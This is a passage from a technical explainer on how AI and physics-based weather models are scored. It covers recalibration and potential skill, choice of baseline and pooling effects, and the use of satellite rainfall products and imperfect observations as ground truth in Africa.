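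The potential CRPS therefore treats some of the errors found in AI models as minor. The three AI rainfall models tested in India predicted too few days above 50 mm. If a forecast of 30 mm usually preceded such days, and lower forecasts did not, recalibration could restore the correct chance of heavy rain. It could not do so if a model gave the same forecast before heavy and moderate rain.

On forecasts from 2020, GraphCast had a better potential CRPS than ECMWF's main physical model for pressure, temperature and wind at all lead times from one to ten days. Pangu-Weather beat the physical model for pressure and wind but generally not for temperature. These results are good evidence that AI models don't succeed on benchmarks just because the benchmarks score by squared error. The evidence is weaker for places with few stations, because Gneiting and colleagues used ECMWF's analyses as the ground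 truth.

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* extends the method to extremes by counting only the part of the CRPS above or below a threshold. GraphCast again did better than the physical model, even for values that broke monthly records. Earlier research had found that physical models were better at forecasting records. The two results probably differ because AI models understate extremes but still tend to give higher values before more extreme weather. A follow-up study of records in 2022 found that AI models predicted them less often than the physical model did, and attributed the differences in ranking mainly to miscalibration.

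### Recalibrated forecasts in East Africa

Weather services in Kenya and Ethiopia have used recalibrated rainfall forecasts routinely for about three years. A neural network corrects the ECMWF ensemble, using its forecasts of cloud, wind and moisture as well as rain. It can produce 1,000 possible rainfall maps for each of seven lead times in under half an hour on an ordinary desktop computer. In *Improved rainfall forecasts in daily use over East Africa*, Cooper, Nath and colleagues (2026) compared the network with simpler corrections and with two AI models, FuXi and GraphCast. They trained the corrections on data from 2018 to 2021 and tested them on a year starting in June 2023.

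Averaged over the region, the raw ECMWF forecasts of daily rainfall became worse than climatology after two to three days. Correcting them with either the network or IDR kept them better than climatology for the full seven days. The raw FuXi and GraphCast forecasts did poorly, but IDR brought both to about the same level as the corrected ECMWF forecasts. A weather service that looked only at raw scores would have rejected two models that were about as informative as the one it used.

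Cooper and colleagues also tested quantile mapping, a common correction that matches the distribution of forecasts to that of observations. If 4 mm an hour is as rare in the forecasts as 6 mm is in the observations, quantile mapping changes every forecast of 4 mm to 6 mm. The correction improved the raw forecasts, but less than IDR did. Many different amounts can follow a forecast of 4 mm, and IDR gives a probability for each.

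The regional average hid differences that matter for choosing a model. GraphCast with IDR scored slightly better than the others overall because it did well over the Congo rainforest, Sudan and South Sudan. In the densely populated parts of Kenya, Ethiopia and Uganda, the network-corrected ECMWF forecasts were better. Over the Congo rainforest, the network improved the ECMWF forecasts but did not reliably make them better than climatology.

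The network also underestimated the chance of very heavy rain, and above about 80 mm a day it did so more than the raw forecasts. Adding quantile mapping corrected how often heavy rain appeared in the forecasts, but made the CRPS worse. A service that prepares for floods might reasonably accept a slightly worse average score to get the frequency of heavy rain right.

The scores come from IMERG, which the researchers also used to fit the corrections, so the scores are weaker evidence that the probabilities match what rain gauges would record.

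### When users receive the raw output

The main objection to judging a model after recalibration is that its users may never receive the recalibrated forecast. Potential skill is the skill a model could have after a good correction, and delivered skill is the skill of the forecast as published. In the West Sahel, potential skill was about +0.05 and delivered skill was −0.68. A farmer there whose app showed the raw ECMWF probabilities would have been much better off using the past frequency of rain.

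The potential CRPS can also make a model look better than it is, because it uses the same outcomes to fit the correction and to score it. On those outcomes, IDR can never do worse than the overall climatology. Suppose a useless model makes forecasts for two days, one wetter than the other. Half the time it will happen to give the higher forecast for the wetter day, and IDR will then produce a perfect score. The rest of the time IDR will pool the two days and match climatology. The useless model therefore has an average skill of 50%. In the table of six days above, the fitted distributions have a skill of about 80%, but nobody should expect them to do as well on new days.

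This problem shrinks with more data. Gneiting and colleagues used about 730 forecasts at each grid point and describe their score as only slightly optimistic. They also argue that a weather service's own forecasts may do better than the potential CRPS suggests, because those forecasts can use information that a single model run lacks. They found that the potential CRPS of ECMWF's main model was close to the actual CRPS of ECMWF's ensemble, though somewhat too good one day ahead and too poor at seven to ten days. But the ensemble was scored against ECMWF's own analyses, and a service with one season of gauge readings should expect a larger gap.

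A stricter test fits the correction to one period and scores it on a later one. *Towards Fair Comparisons* did this for Pangu-Weather and ECMWF's physical model, fitting IDR to 2018 and 2019 and testing it on 2020. For fairly extreme values, such as the hottest 1%, the two models mostly kept the same ranking, but the difference between potential and actual scores generally grew for rarer events. The correction failed completely for records, because IDR assigns probability only to values that occur in its training data and so gives a new record zero probability. Every model then gets the same score for records, however good its forecasts were.

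Defenders of potential skill reply that experienced forecasters interpret a model's output in light of its past errors. If a forecast of 38°C has often preceded temperatures above 40°C, a forecaster who knows this can issue a heat warning even when the forecast is below the warning threshold. This is a good argument for a forecasting office whose staff know the model well, but a poor one for an app that sends the number straight to a phone or an insurance contract that pays out automatically.

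Both kinds of score are useful, but for different decisions. A service choosing which model to invest in should look at potential skill, because a raw score could lead it to reject the most informative model. Before publishing probabilities, it should score exactly what the public will receive, including any correction, on days not used in the fit. Cooper and colleagues took this approach for East Africa, measuring the skill of forecasts that a weather service could produce in time to issue a warning.

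A low potential score is useful even if nobody plans to recalibrate. On the days used for scoring, IDR does at least as well as any other correction that keeps the forecasts in the same order, including no correction. If the potential score is no better than climatology's, the raw forecast cannot be better either, and the service needs a model with more information. A high potential score is a reason to recalibrate, but until someone does, people in Chad would receive the raw probabilities.

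## Which baseline makes a local score meaningful

A skill score depends on the reference forecast as much as on the model. Even with an accurate rain gauge in every field, a badly chosen reference could make a worthless forecast look excellent. Using no reference can make a nearly useless forecast look better than a good one.

### Pooling places with different climates

Suppose a model covers two towns, one where it rains on 10% of days and another where it rains on 90%. Every day it gives the first town a 10% chance of rain and the second a 90% chance. These forecasts contain no information about the day, and anyone with a table of past rainfall could issue them. Their Brier score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 in each town. Across both towns it rains half the time, so someone who scores all the forecasts in one batch might compare them with a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25:

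skill against the pooled frequency = 1 − 0.09/0.25 = 0.64

Against each town's own frequency, the model's skill is 1 − 0.09/0.09 = 0. Its score of 0.64 came only from the difference in how wet the towns are, which residents already know.

In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) used an imaginary planet with two islands and completely unpredictable weather to demonstrate the problem. They drew each island's forecasts and temperatures at random from that island's temperature distribution, so the forecasts had no skill. But the skill score pooled across both islands rose as their average temperatures moved apart.

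Pooling also makes real improvements look small. A model that beat local climatology by 10% in both towns would have a Brier score of 0.081 and a pooled skill of 0.68, only slightly above the 0.64 of the model that just matches local climatology.

The effect can be large for real forecasts. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain a day in the contiguous United States. They used the equitable threat score, which resembles the critical success index but subtracts the hits expected by chance. Pooling the whole country gave a score of about 0.415. When they sorted the locations into six groups by how often such rain falls and averaged the groups' scores, the result was about 0.28, so about a third of the apparent skill came from differences in climate.

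A pooled score also gives more weight to places where the event is common. In another simulation, the forecasts were useless on one island (threat score about 0) and good on the other (0.53), where the event was about 11 times as common. The pooled score was 0.50 because 98% of the hits came from the second island. A pooled rainfall score for West Africa could hide a failure in the dry north in the same way.

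Hamill and Juras recommend scoring places with different climates separately. If a single number is necessary, an evaluator can average the separate skill scores, though these can be erratic where the event is rare. An evaluator can also define the event by local standards, such as a day among the wettest fifth for that place, so that it is equally common everywhere. This may not suit a flood agency that needs to know about 50 mm of rain, however unusual that is locally. Hamill and Juras also suggest a check that any weather service could run, which is to score climatology as if it were a model and confirm that its skill is zero.

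The reference must also match the season. Suppose it never rains in a Sahelian town for half the year and rains on 40% of days in the other half. A constant forecast of the annual frequency, 20%, has a Brier score of 0.16. A forecast based only on the calendar, with 0% in the dry half and 40% in the wet half, scores 0.12. Its skill relative to the constant forecast is therefore 0.25, even though it uses no weather model.

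### Small errors where the weather hardly changes

Many evaluations report only the size of a model's errors, which can mislead in the opposite direction. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Tropical town | Mid-latitude town |
|---|---|---|
| Typical variation around the seasonal average | 1°C | 5°C |
| Typical forecast error | 0.9°C | 1.8°C |
| Skill against climatology | 0.19 | 0.87 |

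The typical error and typical variation are both root-mean-square figures, so the skill is 1 − (error ÷ variation)². The tropical forecast has half the error of the other forecast, but it is hardly better than predicting the average temperature. The other forecast removes most of the uncertainty about a temperature that could easily be 5°C above or below average.

This matters for studies of whether AI weather models serve poor countries as well as rich ones. *SAFE* (Masi and Balestriero, 2025) scored six models by country, region and income group, using ERA5 as the ground truth. It evaluated their 2020 forecasts of temperature about 1.5 km up and of a measure of pressure patterns higher in the atmosphere. For forecasts two or more days ahead, every model had larger errors in richer countries. The table gives GraphCast's results for temperature.

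| Largest difference in root-mean-square error | 12 hours ahead | 3 days | 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between income groups | 0.06°C | 0.21°C | 2.06°C |
| Between countries or territories | 0.53°C | 1.07°C | 4.51°C |

Masi and Balestriero describe the growing gap between income groups as a bias against high-income countries. But many low-income countries are in the tropics, where temperature varies less from day to day. As a forecast loses information, its error approaches a level set by how variable the weather is, so by the tenth day we would expect larger errors in Germany than in Chad even if the forecasts were equally uninformative in both.

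Under their fairness measures, a model is ideal if its error is the same everywhere. In the two invented towns, an error of 1°C in both would satisfy this test but give the tropical town a forecast no better than climatology. A model can also seem fairer if its forecasts stay closer to the seasonal average. If temperatures typically vary by 1°C in one place and 5°C in another, always forecasting the seasonal average gives errors of 1°C and 5°C, a gap of 4°C. An equally uninformative forecast that varies as much as the weather has errors √2 times as large, so the gap is 5.7°C. FuXi had the smallest gap between income groups at ten days, 1.60°C, and forecasts that stay closer to the average could be part of the reason.

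The 12-hour forecast results are more worrying for poor countries. Four of the six models had their largest temperature errors in low-income countries, even though the weather there generally varies less. But the differences were under 0.1°C, and ERA5 may be wrong by more than that where stations are scarce. A test of GraphCast against observations from African stations found errors about twice those typical of Europe.

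SAFE is still useful for choosing a model within one country, because all six models are scored on the same weather there. To compare countries, it would also need to report the error of each country's climatology.

Linsenmeier and Shrader (2023), in *Global inequalities in weather forecasts*, reached the opposite conclusion for physical models. They found that temperature forecasts made a week ahead for rich countries have, on average, been more accurate than those made a day ahead for poor ones. The results may differ because the two studies examined different models, but the choice of measure alone can also reverse such a ranking, as it does for the two towns.

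The tropics do not always score worst against climatology either. Gneiting and colleagues found that GraphCast had less skill in the tropics than in the middle latitudes at short lead times, but apparently more at longer ones. *SimCast-S2S* (2026) reports that an AI model and ECMWF's physical model both had the most skill in the tropics when forecasting rainfall several weeks ahead. The best results were along the equatorial Pacific, so they are weak evidence about the Sahel.

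### Regional scores in the AI Weather Quest

ECMWF runs a competition, the AI Weather Quest, that avoids much of the pooling problem. Since August 2025, teams have submitted weekly global forecasts of temperature, pressure and rain for 19 to 25 and 26 to 32 days ahead. For each place, they give the chance that the week will fall in each fifth of the local climatology, from the driest fifth to the wettest, for example. ECMWF's *Evaluation System* sets out the ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score to ordered categories:

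RPS = Σₖ (Yₖ − Oₖ)²

Yₖ is the stated chance that the outcome falls in the lowest k fifths, and Oₖ is 1 if it does and 0 if not. The reference forecast gives each fifth a 20% chance, so its Yₖ values are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. Its expected score is 0.16 + 0.24 + 0.24 + 0.16 = 0.80 everywhere, so a wet or changeable climate doesn't count for more than a dry or stable one. For rain, ECMWF leaves out places so dry that even the wettest fifth starts at 0 mm.

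Forecasts this far ahead have little skill. From December 2025 to February 2026, ECMWF's physical model scored 0.062 for temperature and 0.013 for rain in the earlier of the two forecast weeks, according to a team's presentation in ECMWF's *DJF Awards Webinar* (2026). The team's method, which combines raw and corrected versions of that model, scored 0.089 and 0.065.

A team at ICPAC, a climate centre in Kenya that serves East Africa, made forecasts with ECMWF's open AI model, AIFS. ECMWF's *SON Awards Webinar* (2025) includes ten weeks of the team's results. The scores were mostly close to zero for temperature and pressure, but ranged from −1.00 to −1.45 for rain. Giving a 100% chance to a random one of the five categories would score −1.0 on average, and always giving it to the wettest would score −1.5. Scores this low suggest a recurring error in the rainfall amounts, which recalibration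 might fix.

These scores were global, but a forecaster in Nairobi needs to know how the model did over Kenya. ECMWF also publishes every competing model's scores for five latitude bands and six continents, and the share of locations where each model beats climatology. These regions are still very large, and the one for Africa is a rectangle that covers the Sahara, the Congo rainforest and most of Saudi Arabia. However, ECMWF releases the forecasts and the scoring code, so Chad's weather service could calculate a score for Chad alone.

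ECMWF decided in 2026 to add regional scores to the public leaderboards. According to ECMWF's *Advisory Board Meeting #1 Summary of results* (2026), board members thought this could attract smaller weather services that forecast only for their own area.

### Choosing the reference

The competition also shows that a model's apparent skill depends on the baseline. *The AI Weather Quest* (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026) reports that five models beat climatology at both lead times in the first three-month period, and seven did in the second. But very few clearly beat the best physical models, and those that did used a physical model's output. A country with no forecasts for the third week ahead could benefit from any of the seven, but one that already receives ECMWF's forecasts would gain little from most of them.

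Local climatology is the minimum standard, because a forecast that cannot beat it adds nothing to a table of past weather. For the next day or two, persistence is often harder to beat. It assumes that tomorrow will be like today. Let σ² be the variance of temperature around its seasonal average and ρ the correlation between one day and the next. The mean squared errors are:

climatology: σ²

persistence: 2σ²(1 − ρ)

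Persistence therefore does better whenever ρ is above 0.5. Damped persistence does better still. It assumes that only a fraction ρ of today's departure from the average will remain tomorrow, and its mean squared error is σ²(1 − ρ²). The next table gives the skill of one invented model with a mean squared error of 0.45, in a place where σ² is 1 and ρ is 0.8.

| Reference | Mean squared error of the reference | Skill of the model |
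|---|---|---|
| Local climatology | 1.00 | +0.55 |
| System now in use | 0.60 | +0.25 |
| Persistence | 0.40 | −0.13 |
| Damped persistence | 0.36 | −0.25 |
| Local forecaster | 0.30 | −0.50 |

The model easily beats climatology and the system it would replace, but it is less accurate than assuming that tomorrow's temperature will match today's reading.

The right comparison for a service deciding whether to switch is the system now in use. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* compares forecasts with ECMWF's raw physical ensemble by region. Google's WeatherNext 2 was 31% to 32% better than that ensemble at forecasting whether extreme heat would occur over Asia. EMOS, the standard statistical correction, improved the ensemble by only 2% to 3% over Africa.

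However, an improvement on a poor system may not be enough. In the West Sahel, ECMWF's raw ensemble had a Brier score of 0.32 for rain the next day, and climatology scored 0.19. A model that improved on the ensemble by 30% would score 0.224, so its skill against climatology would still be −0.18. A service should therefore compare a new model with both its existing forecasts and climatology. If the service already corrects its forecasts before publishing them, the new model has to beat the corrected version.

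A local forecaster is often the most demanding reference, because they may combine several models with satellite images and years of experience. The comparison requires forecasts written down before the outcome, which many offices don't keep. It can be unfair to a forecaster who says only "rain" or "no rain". If each answer is right 80% of the time, treating the answers as probabilities of 100% and 0% gives a Brier score of 0.20. Converting them to 80% and 20%, using the forecaster's past record, gives 0.16. A model that scores 0.18 would beat the forecaster only under the first method. If forecasters will see the model's output at work, testing whether they do better with it than without it is also worthwhile.

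### When the local record is short

A station that opened two years ago has only two readings for any calendar date, too few for a climatology. The usual remedy is to include nearby dates. For each date, the AI Weather Quest takes five weekly values from each of 20 years, 100 in all, using weeks that start up to four days before or after it. Nath and colleagues cite a similar benchmark for tropical rain, which also pools nearby dates but uses satellite estimates. Two years of station data would give only ten values by the Quest's method, and a much wider window would mix the dry season with the wet one.

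A service can also borrow from neighbouring stations by taking a weighted average:

estimated frequency = (n × local frequency + m × regional frequency) ÷ (n + m)

Here n is the number of local days, and m is the weight given to the regional frequency. If it rained on 15 of 30 days at the new station and the regional frequency is 30%, setting m to 30 gives an estimate of 40%. The service can choose m by testing several values at older stations, using only a short part of each station's record. The neighbouring stations must have a similar climate, or the estimate will mix different climates, as a pooled reference does.

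Scoring a model on the same days that supplied the climatology makes the climatology look too good, as Hamill and Juras warn. If the true frequency of rain is f and the service estimates it from n independent days, the expected Brier score of the estimate is f(1 − f)(1 − 1/n) on those days and f(1 − f)(1 + 1/n) on new ones. With f = 0.3 and n = 10, the scores are 0.189 and 0.231. A forecast that always gave the true 30% would score 0.21, so its skill would be about −0.11 on the old days and +0.09 on the new ones. With 100 independent days, the distortion shrinks to about 1% either way. ECMWF's *Verification methodology* uses an out-of-sample climatology. A service with a few years of data can build one by leaving out each year in turn.

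In *AIFS-SUBS*, Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues (2026) favour recent years for training because the climate is changing. A baseline built from cooler decades is also too easy to beat, since a model gains skill just by forecasting today's warmer average.

Persistence and the current system don't need a long history, so a new station can compare a model with them almost immediately. But skill scores are biased in small samples. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* (Wheatcroft, 2019) considers two equally accurate systems with independent, normally distributed errors. Over N forecasts, the expected skill of one against the other is 1 − N/(N − 2). With ten forecasts this is −0.25, whichever system is the reference, so a new model as good as the old one would on average look much worse. The difference between their scores doesn't have this bias, and Wheatcroft prefers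 it. A service with a short record should at least report that difference alongside the skill score.

### References for classifiers

For a classifier, the equivalent of climatology is the local base rate, the share of cases in that place that belong to each category. Suppose a crop disease affects 2% of plants in a district. A model that detects the disease from photographs with 97% accuracy is less accurate than a rule that calls every plant healthy, which is right 98% of the time.

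Pooling can also inflate a classifier's score. Developers often report the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a random diseased plant above a random healthy one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. If one district has the disease in 10% of plants and another in 90%, a model that recognises only the district and gives every plant the local disease rate scores 0.5 within each district but 0.90 on the pooled data. Hamill and Juras found the same inflation in scores for weather forecasts.

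Where people already do the job, current practice is a more useful baseline than the base rate. Suppose the disease affects 10% of plants. Predicting a 10% chance for every plant gives a Brier score of 0.09, and the model scores 0.07, so its skill against the base rate is +0.22. But if an agricultural officer's "diseased" and "healthy" calls are each right 95% of the time, treating them as 95% and 5% chances of disease gives a score of 0.0475, and the model's skill against the officer is −0.47. Replacing the officer with the model would be a mistake, but in a district that no officer visits, the model could still help farmers decide which plants to check.

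## Whether satellites and reanalyses can stand in for ground truth

A weather service may have no record to score a model against. Su, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Precipitation observing network gaps limit climate change impact assessment*, counted the rain gauges with accessible records from 1900 to 2022. Europe had 2.4 per 1,000 square kilometres and Africa had 0.09. Only 13.4% of the world's land reached WMO's minimum density for measuring annual rainfall. Researchers therefore often score forecasts against satellite estimates or a reanalysis. This works if the substitute's errors are small, and it can work with large errors if they are unrelated to those of the model being tested.

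### How satellites estimate rain

Most satellites measure rain indirectly. *Validation of Satellite Precipitation Estimates over the Western Cape Region, South Africa* (de Waal, Maranan and colleagues) describes the two main methods. One uses infrared sensors on geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on the equator, to measure the temperature of cloud tops. Thunderstorms have high, cold tops, so an algorithm can estimate rainfall from the temperature. One early version assumed that rainfall was proportional to the share of an area under cloud colder than 235 K (−38°C). Such methods can mistake high cloud for rain and miss rain from low, warm cloud.

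Microwave sensors give more direct evidence, because raindrops and ice particles alter the microwave radiation rising from the Earth. But these sensors fly on low-orbiting satellites, which pass over any one place only occasionally. Huffman, Bolvin and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithm Theoretical Basis Document (ATBD)*, explain how IMERG fills the gaps. It moves the rain seen in each pass along with the weather, forwards and backwards in time, and adds infrared estimates when the nearest pass is more than 30 minutes before or after. IMERG calibrates the microwave estimates using data from a satellite that also carries a radar.

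The result can still be too wet or too dry for months at a time, so the most accurate version of IMERG, released about three and a half months later, also uses rain gauges. The algorithm adds up the satellite estimates for the month and combines the total with a map of monthly gauge readings. It then multiplies every half-hourly estimate by the ratio of the combined total to the satellite total. If the satellites give 80 mm for the month and the combined total is 120 mm, the ratio is 1.5, and a day's estimate of 10 mm becomes 15 mm.

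This correction improves the monthly total but not the timing. If the satellites missed a storm on the 12th, that day stays dry, and the algorithm spreads the missing rain over the other wet days. A daily forecast that correctly predicted the storm would get a bad score.

The correction also adds the least information where gauges are few. The gauge map shows how far each month's rainfall departs from the long-term average, with the departure set to zero far from any station. It could therefore show normal rainfall in a remote part of Chad during a drought. IMERG relies mainly on the satellites in such places, because its algorithm gives more weight to the source with the smaller estimated error.

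Huffman and colleagues rate the monthly estimates by the number of gauges that would give the same accuracy in a box 2.5 degrees wide. They treat fewer than three as poor and ten or more as good. At the equator, such a box covers about 77,000 square kilometres and, at Africa's average density, would contain about seven gauges, only one or two of them with long and nearly complete records. A box of the same width in central Europe would contain about 120. African gauges are unevenly spread, so many boxes there have fewer than seven.

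A reanalysis also covers every location, and whether it is a better substitute than a satellite product depends on the climate. De Waal and colleagues compared both kinds with 22 gauges in South Africa's Western Cape from 2012 to 2021. Only two of the gauges report through WMO's international telecommunication system, so most of them probably had no influence on the products. ERA5 and a product that blends reanalysis with other data were better than the satellite products IMERG and CHIRPS at separating wet days from dry ones, but all the products did poorly on the heaviest 5% of days. The Western Cape gets its rain from winter fronts, which global models represent well. But in tropical Africa, where most rain comes from thunderstorms, de Waal and colleagues report that satellite products do best.

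### Four models and three records of African rain

Nath and colleagues tested whether the choice of satellite product changes how well AI models appear to perform in Africa. They compared three Google models, GraphCast, GenCast and the Functional Generative Network (FGN), with the ensemble from ECMWF's physical model, IFS. GraphCast produces a single forecast, while the others produce ensembles.

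The researchers used IMERG and two other products that combine satellite and gauge data as ground truth. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration developed one, RFEv2, for a famine early-warning system. The other, CHIRPS, comes from the University of California, Santa Barbara, and is widely used to monitor drought in Africa.

The researchers recalibrated every model with isotonic distributional regression, fitted separately for each product and lead time. They pooled data from places with similar climates. They held out two years at a time between 2020 and 2025, fitted the regression to the other years and scored the forecasts on the held-out ones. For the ensembles, they recalibrated the average of the members, which worked better than using every member.

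They then compared each model's CRPS with that of a climatology based on the same product, and split the results into wet and dry areas. A grid cell counted as wet in a given month if its long-term average for that month was at least 1 mm a day.

| Reference | All of Africa | Wet areas | Dry areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMERG | AI models better than IFS | AI models better by about 0.007 mm an hour | Negligible differences between models |
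| RFEv2 | No significant difference | AI models better by about 0.0035 mm an hour | Negligible differences between models |
| CHIRPS | Every model except GraphCast worse than climatology | AI models better by about 0.0035 mm an hour | Every model worse than climatology |

Each of the three products supports a different conclusion when results are averaged over the whole continent. A government that used only IMERG would have a reason to replace IFS with an AI model, while one that used only CHIRPS might decide that most of the forecasts were worthless.

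Nath and colleagues trace most of the disagreement to the dry areas and to a flaw in CHIRPS. CHIRPS corrects its estimates by multiplication, so where the long-term average is zero, the estimate is always zero. Climatology then predicts no rain and gets a perfect CRPS of 0, while a forecast that allows any chance of rain scores worse, even if rain does fall.

This flaw could also explain why GraphCast did better than the other models. Against CHIRPS, GraphCast was worse than climatology in dry areas by only about 0.001 mm an hour, compared with 0.015 to 0.02 for the others. Nath and colleagues suggest that a single forecast is more likely than an ensemble to show no rain. If one of 50 ensemble members has 5 mm and the rest have none, the average is 0.1 mm, which is not a dry forecast. GraphCast may therefore have matched CHIRPS's artificial zeros without being any better at forecasting desert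 weather.

The researchers acknowledge that GraphCast's advantage could also arise because weather models tend to produce too much very light rain, especially over deserts. But in that case GraphCast should have shown the same advantage in dry areas against IMERG and RFEv2, where the differences were negligible. The flaw in CHIRPS is therefore the likelier explanation, though only station data from the dry areas could settle the question.

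Restricting the test to wet areas removes most of the places where CHIRPS is fixed at zero. In these areas, the AI models beat IFS against all three products. Their advantage was only half as large against RFEv2 and CHIRPS, but IFS's advantage over climatology was also half as large against those two. Nath and colleagues suggest that these two products may limit how much skill any forecast can show.

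Some results still depended on the reference dataset. From June to September, the main rainy season in West Africa, IFS lost its advantage over climatology after five to seven days. The AI models lost theirs at around seven days when checked against RFEv2 and CHIRPS, but kept it when checked against IMERG. Above 2,000 metres, the AI models had no clear advantage in wet areas. In dry areas at that height, IFS did better when checked against RFEv2 and CHIRPS, possibly because its finer grid represents mountains more accurately.

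### How much better the AI models were

Nath and colleagues also compared GraphCast and FGN with IFS in each grid cell, for 2024 and 2025 only. Where the difference was statistically significant, the median improvement in CRPS was about 5% for both models. This held for most seasons, lead times and products, although the results against CHIRPS varied much more from place to place. At longer lead times, FGN's significant improvements covered a larger area than GraphCast's.

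The gains measured against IMERG were 3% to 5% in the Congo Basin and 7% to 10% in much of eastern and southern Africa outside the June to September season. Around Cameroon and Gabon, the June to September gain was more than 15% one day ahead but 2% to 5% at longer lead times.

The median of 5% probably overstates the typical gain across the continent, because it excludes cells where the difference was not significant. Suppose the true gain is 2% everywhere and each cell's estimate has a typical random error of two percentage points. At the 10% significance level that Nath and colleagues used, a cell counts only if its estimate is above about 3.3% or below −3.3%. About a quarter of the cells would count, and their median gain would be about 4%, twice the true figure. In the actual study, about a quarter of cells were significant against CHIRPS for forecasts up to five days ahead, and more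 than half were significant for FGN against IMERG in most cases.

The study has other limits. Google had adjusted the operational versions of its models with data from 2016 to 2022, which overlaps with the first three test years. The cell-by-cell comparison avoids this problem by using later years. ECMWF also changed IFS during the study, refining the ensemble's grid from about 18 km to 9 km in June 2023. The study does not examine extreme rainfall separately.

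The most serious gap is that Nath and colleagues did not check any forecast directly against weather stations. Gauge readings entered the test only through the three products. A 5% improvement in predicting IMERG could mean a larger or smaller improvement in predicting rainfall at a gauge.

Google.org, Google's charitable arm, paid for this test of Google's models. Nath and colleagues state that it had no role in the design, analysis, interpretation or decision to submit the paper. They thank several people for feedback on the design, including Ilan Price, the lead author of the GenCast paper. One of the study's authors works at ECMWF, which makes the competing model. The rainfall products and AI models are public, so another group could repeat the test and add station data.

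### Scoring against an imperfect record

Random errors in the reference make all forecasts look worse, and can make a vague forecast look better than an accurate one. Suppose the true temperature typically differs from the centre of a forecast by 2°C, and the thermometer has a random error of 1.5°C. The readings typically differ from that centre by √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5°C. One forecaster correctly states a spread of 2°C and another states 2.5°C. With normal distributions, their average CRPS is as follows.

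| CRPS (°C, lower is better) | Stated spread 2°C | Stated spread 2.5°C |
|---|---|---|
| Against the true temperature | 1.128 | 1.144 |
| Against the thermometer | 1.426 | 1.410 |
| Against the thermometer, after adding its error to both forecasts | 1.410 | 1.419 |

The overly vague forecast scores better against the thermometer. The remedy in the last row is to forecast the thermometer's reading instead of the temperature. The evaluator widens both forecasts by the thermometer's error, and the better forecaster again gets the better score. With an ensemble, this means adding a random error to each member. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) states more generally that a proper score remains proper when the evaluator adds the observation error to the forecast in this way.

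Scores from places with different observation errors cannot be compared directly. A good forecast for Chad could score worse than a poor one for Germany because the reference data for Chad are noisier. To compare them, an evaluator needs to estimate the score each forecast would have had against the truth. For squared error, this means subtracting the variance of the observation error from each score.

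*Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models* (Naveau and Bessac, 2018) compares two ways of doing this for other scores. An earlier method by Christopher Ferro requires only the distribution of observation errors. Naveau and Bessac's method averages the ordinary score over the true values that could have produced each reading, and it also requires the distribution of true values. Both methods give the right score on average, but Naveau and Bessac's varies less by chance, which is useful when the record is short.

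Random errors in the reference data also make one model's percentage improvement over another look smaller. If an AI model has a mean squared error of 3 and a physical model has 4, the AI model's error is 25% lower. A reference with an error variance of 4 raises these figures to 7 and 8, so the improvement appears to be only 12.5%. Larger random errors in RFEv2 and CHIRPS could therefore explain why the AI models' advantage was smaller when measured against those datasets than against IMERG.

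Errors in rainfall data are harder to correct than errors in temperature data. Naveau and Bessac model measured rainfall as the true amount multiplied by a random factor. This can represent a satellite that reports 6 mm instead of 10 mm, but not one that misses a storm or reports rain that never reached the ground. All these corrections also depend on knowing how large the errors are, which is difficult where there are few gauges to measure them.

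Nath and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by recalibrating the forecasts to each product, which builds the product's random errors into the forecast distributions. This is reasonable for comparing models, but a 70% chance of rain from a model recalibrated to IMERG is a 70% chance that IMERG will show rain, and a farmer needs to know the chance of rain in the field.

### Estimating errors from three sources

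Triple collocation is a method for estimating the size of each source's errors without knowing the truth. It uses three measurements of the same quantity and assumes that each equals the truth plus a random error that averages zero. If the three errors are unrelated to one another and to the truth, the error variance of source A is:

error variance of A = average of (A − B) × (A − C)

The truth cancels out of both differences, leaving A's squared error plus products of unrelated errors, which average zero. The table gives an invented example with four weeks of rainfall. The forecast is one of the three sources, so the method also estimates the forecast's error.

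| Rainfall (mm) | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth (unknown to the evaluator) | 20 | 30 | 40 | 26 |
| Gauges | 22 | 32 | 38 | 24 |
| Satellite | 26 | 24 | 46 | 20 |
| Forecast | 24 | 26 | 36 | 30 |

The gauges differ from the satellite by −4, 8, −8 and 4 mm, and from the forecast by −2, 6, 2 and −6 mm. Multiplying the two differences for each week gives 8, 48, −16 and −24, which average 4, so the gauges' typical error is √4 = 2 mm. The same calculation gives 6 mm for the satellite and 4 mm for the forecast. These results match the errors in the table exactly because the invented errors are perfectly unrelated. Real errors are at best unrelated on average, so the method needs many more than four weeks of data.

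The method's assumptions are hard to meet. If one source always reads too high, or exaggerates the difference between wet and dry weeks, the evaluator has to correct that before comparing it with the others. *Exploitation of error correlation in a large analysis validation* (2021) also warns evaluators to expect some correlation between errors, because the sources usually measure areas or periods of different sizes. A satellite and a forecast that average over a large grid cell will both miss a downpour at a single gauge. On a dry day, a rainfall source can only err by being too wet, so weekly or monthly totals suit the method better than daily ones.

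The method may also give no result where people most need one. *Assimilation of the SCATSAR-SWI with SURFEX* (2020), which applied it to soil moisture in Austria, kept only locations where all three sources were clearly correlated with each other. That rule could exclude much of a region with few observations.

### Conclusions that hold for every product

A simpler precaution is to report only the conclusions that hold against every available product. In the African study, AI models beat IFS in wet areas whichever product is used. Their advantage over IFS across the whole continent, and over climatology beyond a week in the West African rainy season, depends on the product.

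This rule stops a service from choosing the product that makes a model look best. But it can also discard a true finding because one product has a known fault, as CHIRPS does in deserts. Leaving out the affected areas is reasonable if the evaluator decides to do so before seeing the scores. Otherwise the evaluator could keep removing areas until the products agreed. Nath and colleagues also defined the wet areas separately for each product, so the three tests did not cover exactly the same places. Using only cells that all three products class as wet would give a cleaner comparison.

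Agreement between products is stronger evidence if their errors are independent. Suppose each of three products has a 20% chance of ranking two models in the wrong order. If the errors are independent, all three will be wrong only 0.8% of the time, but if they share a cause, that figure could be as high as 20%.

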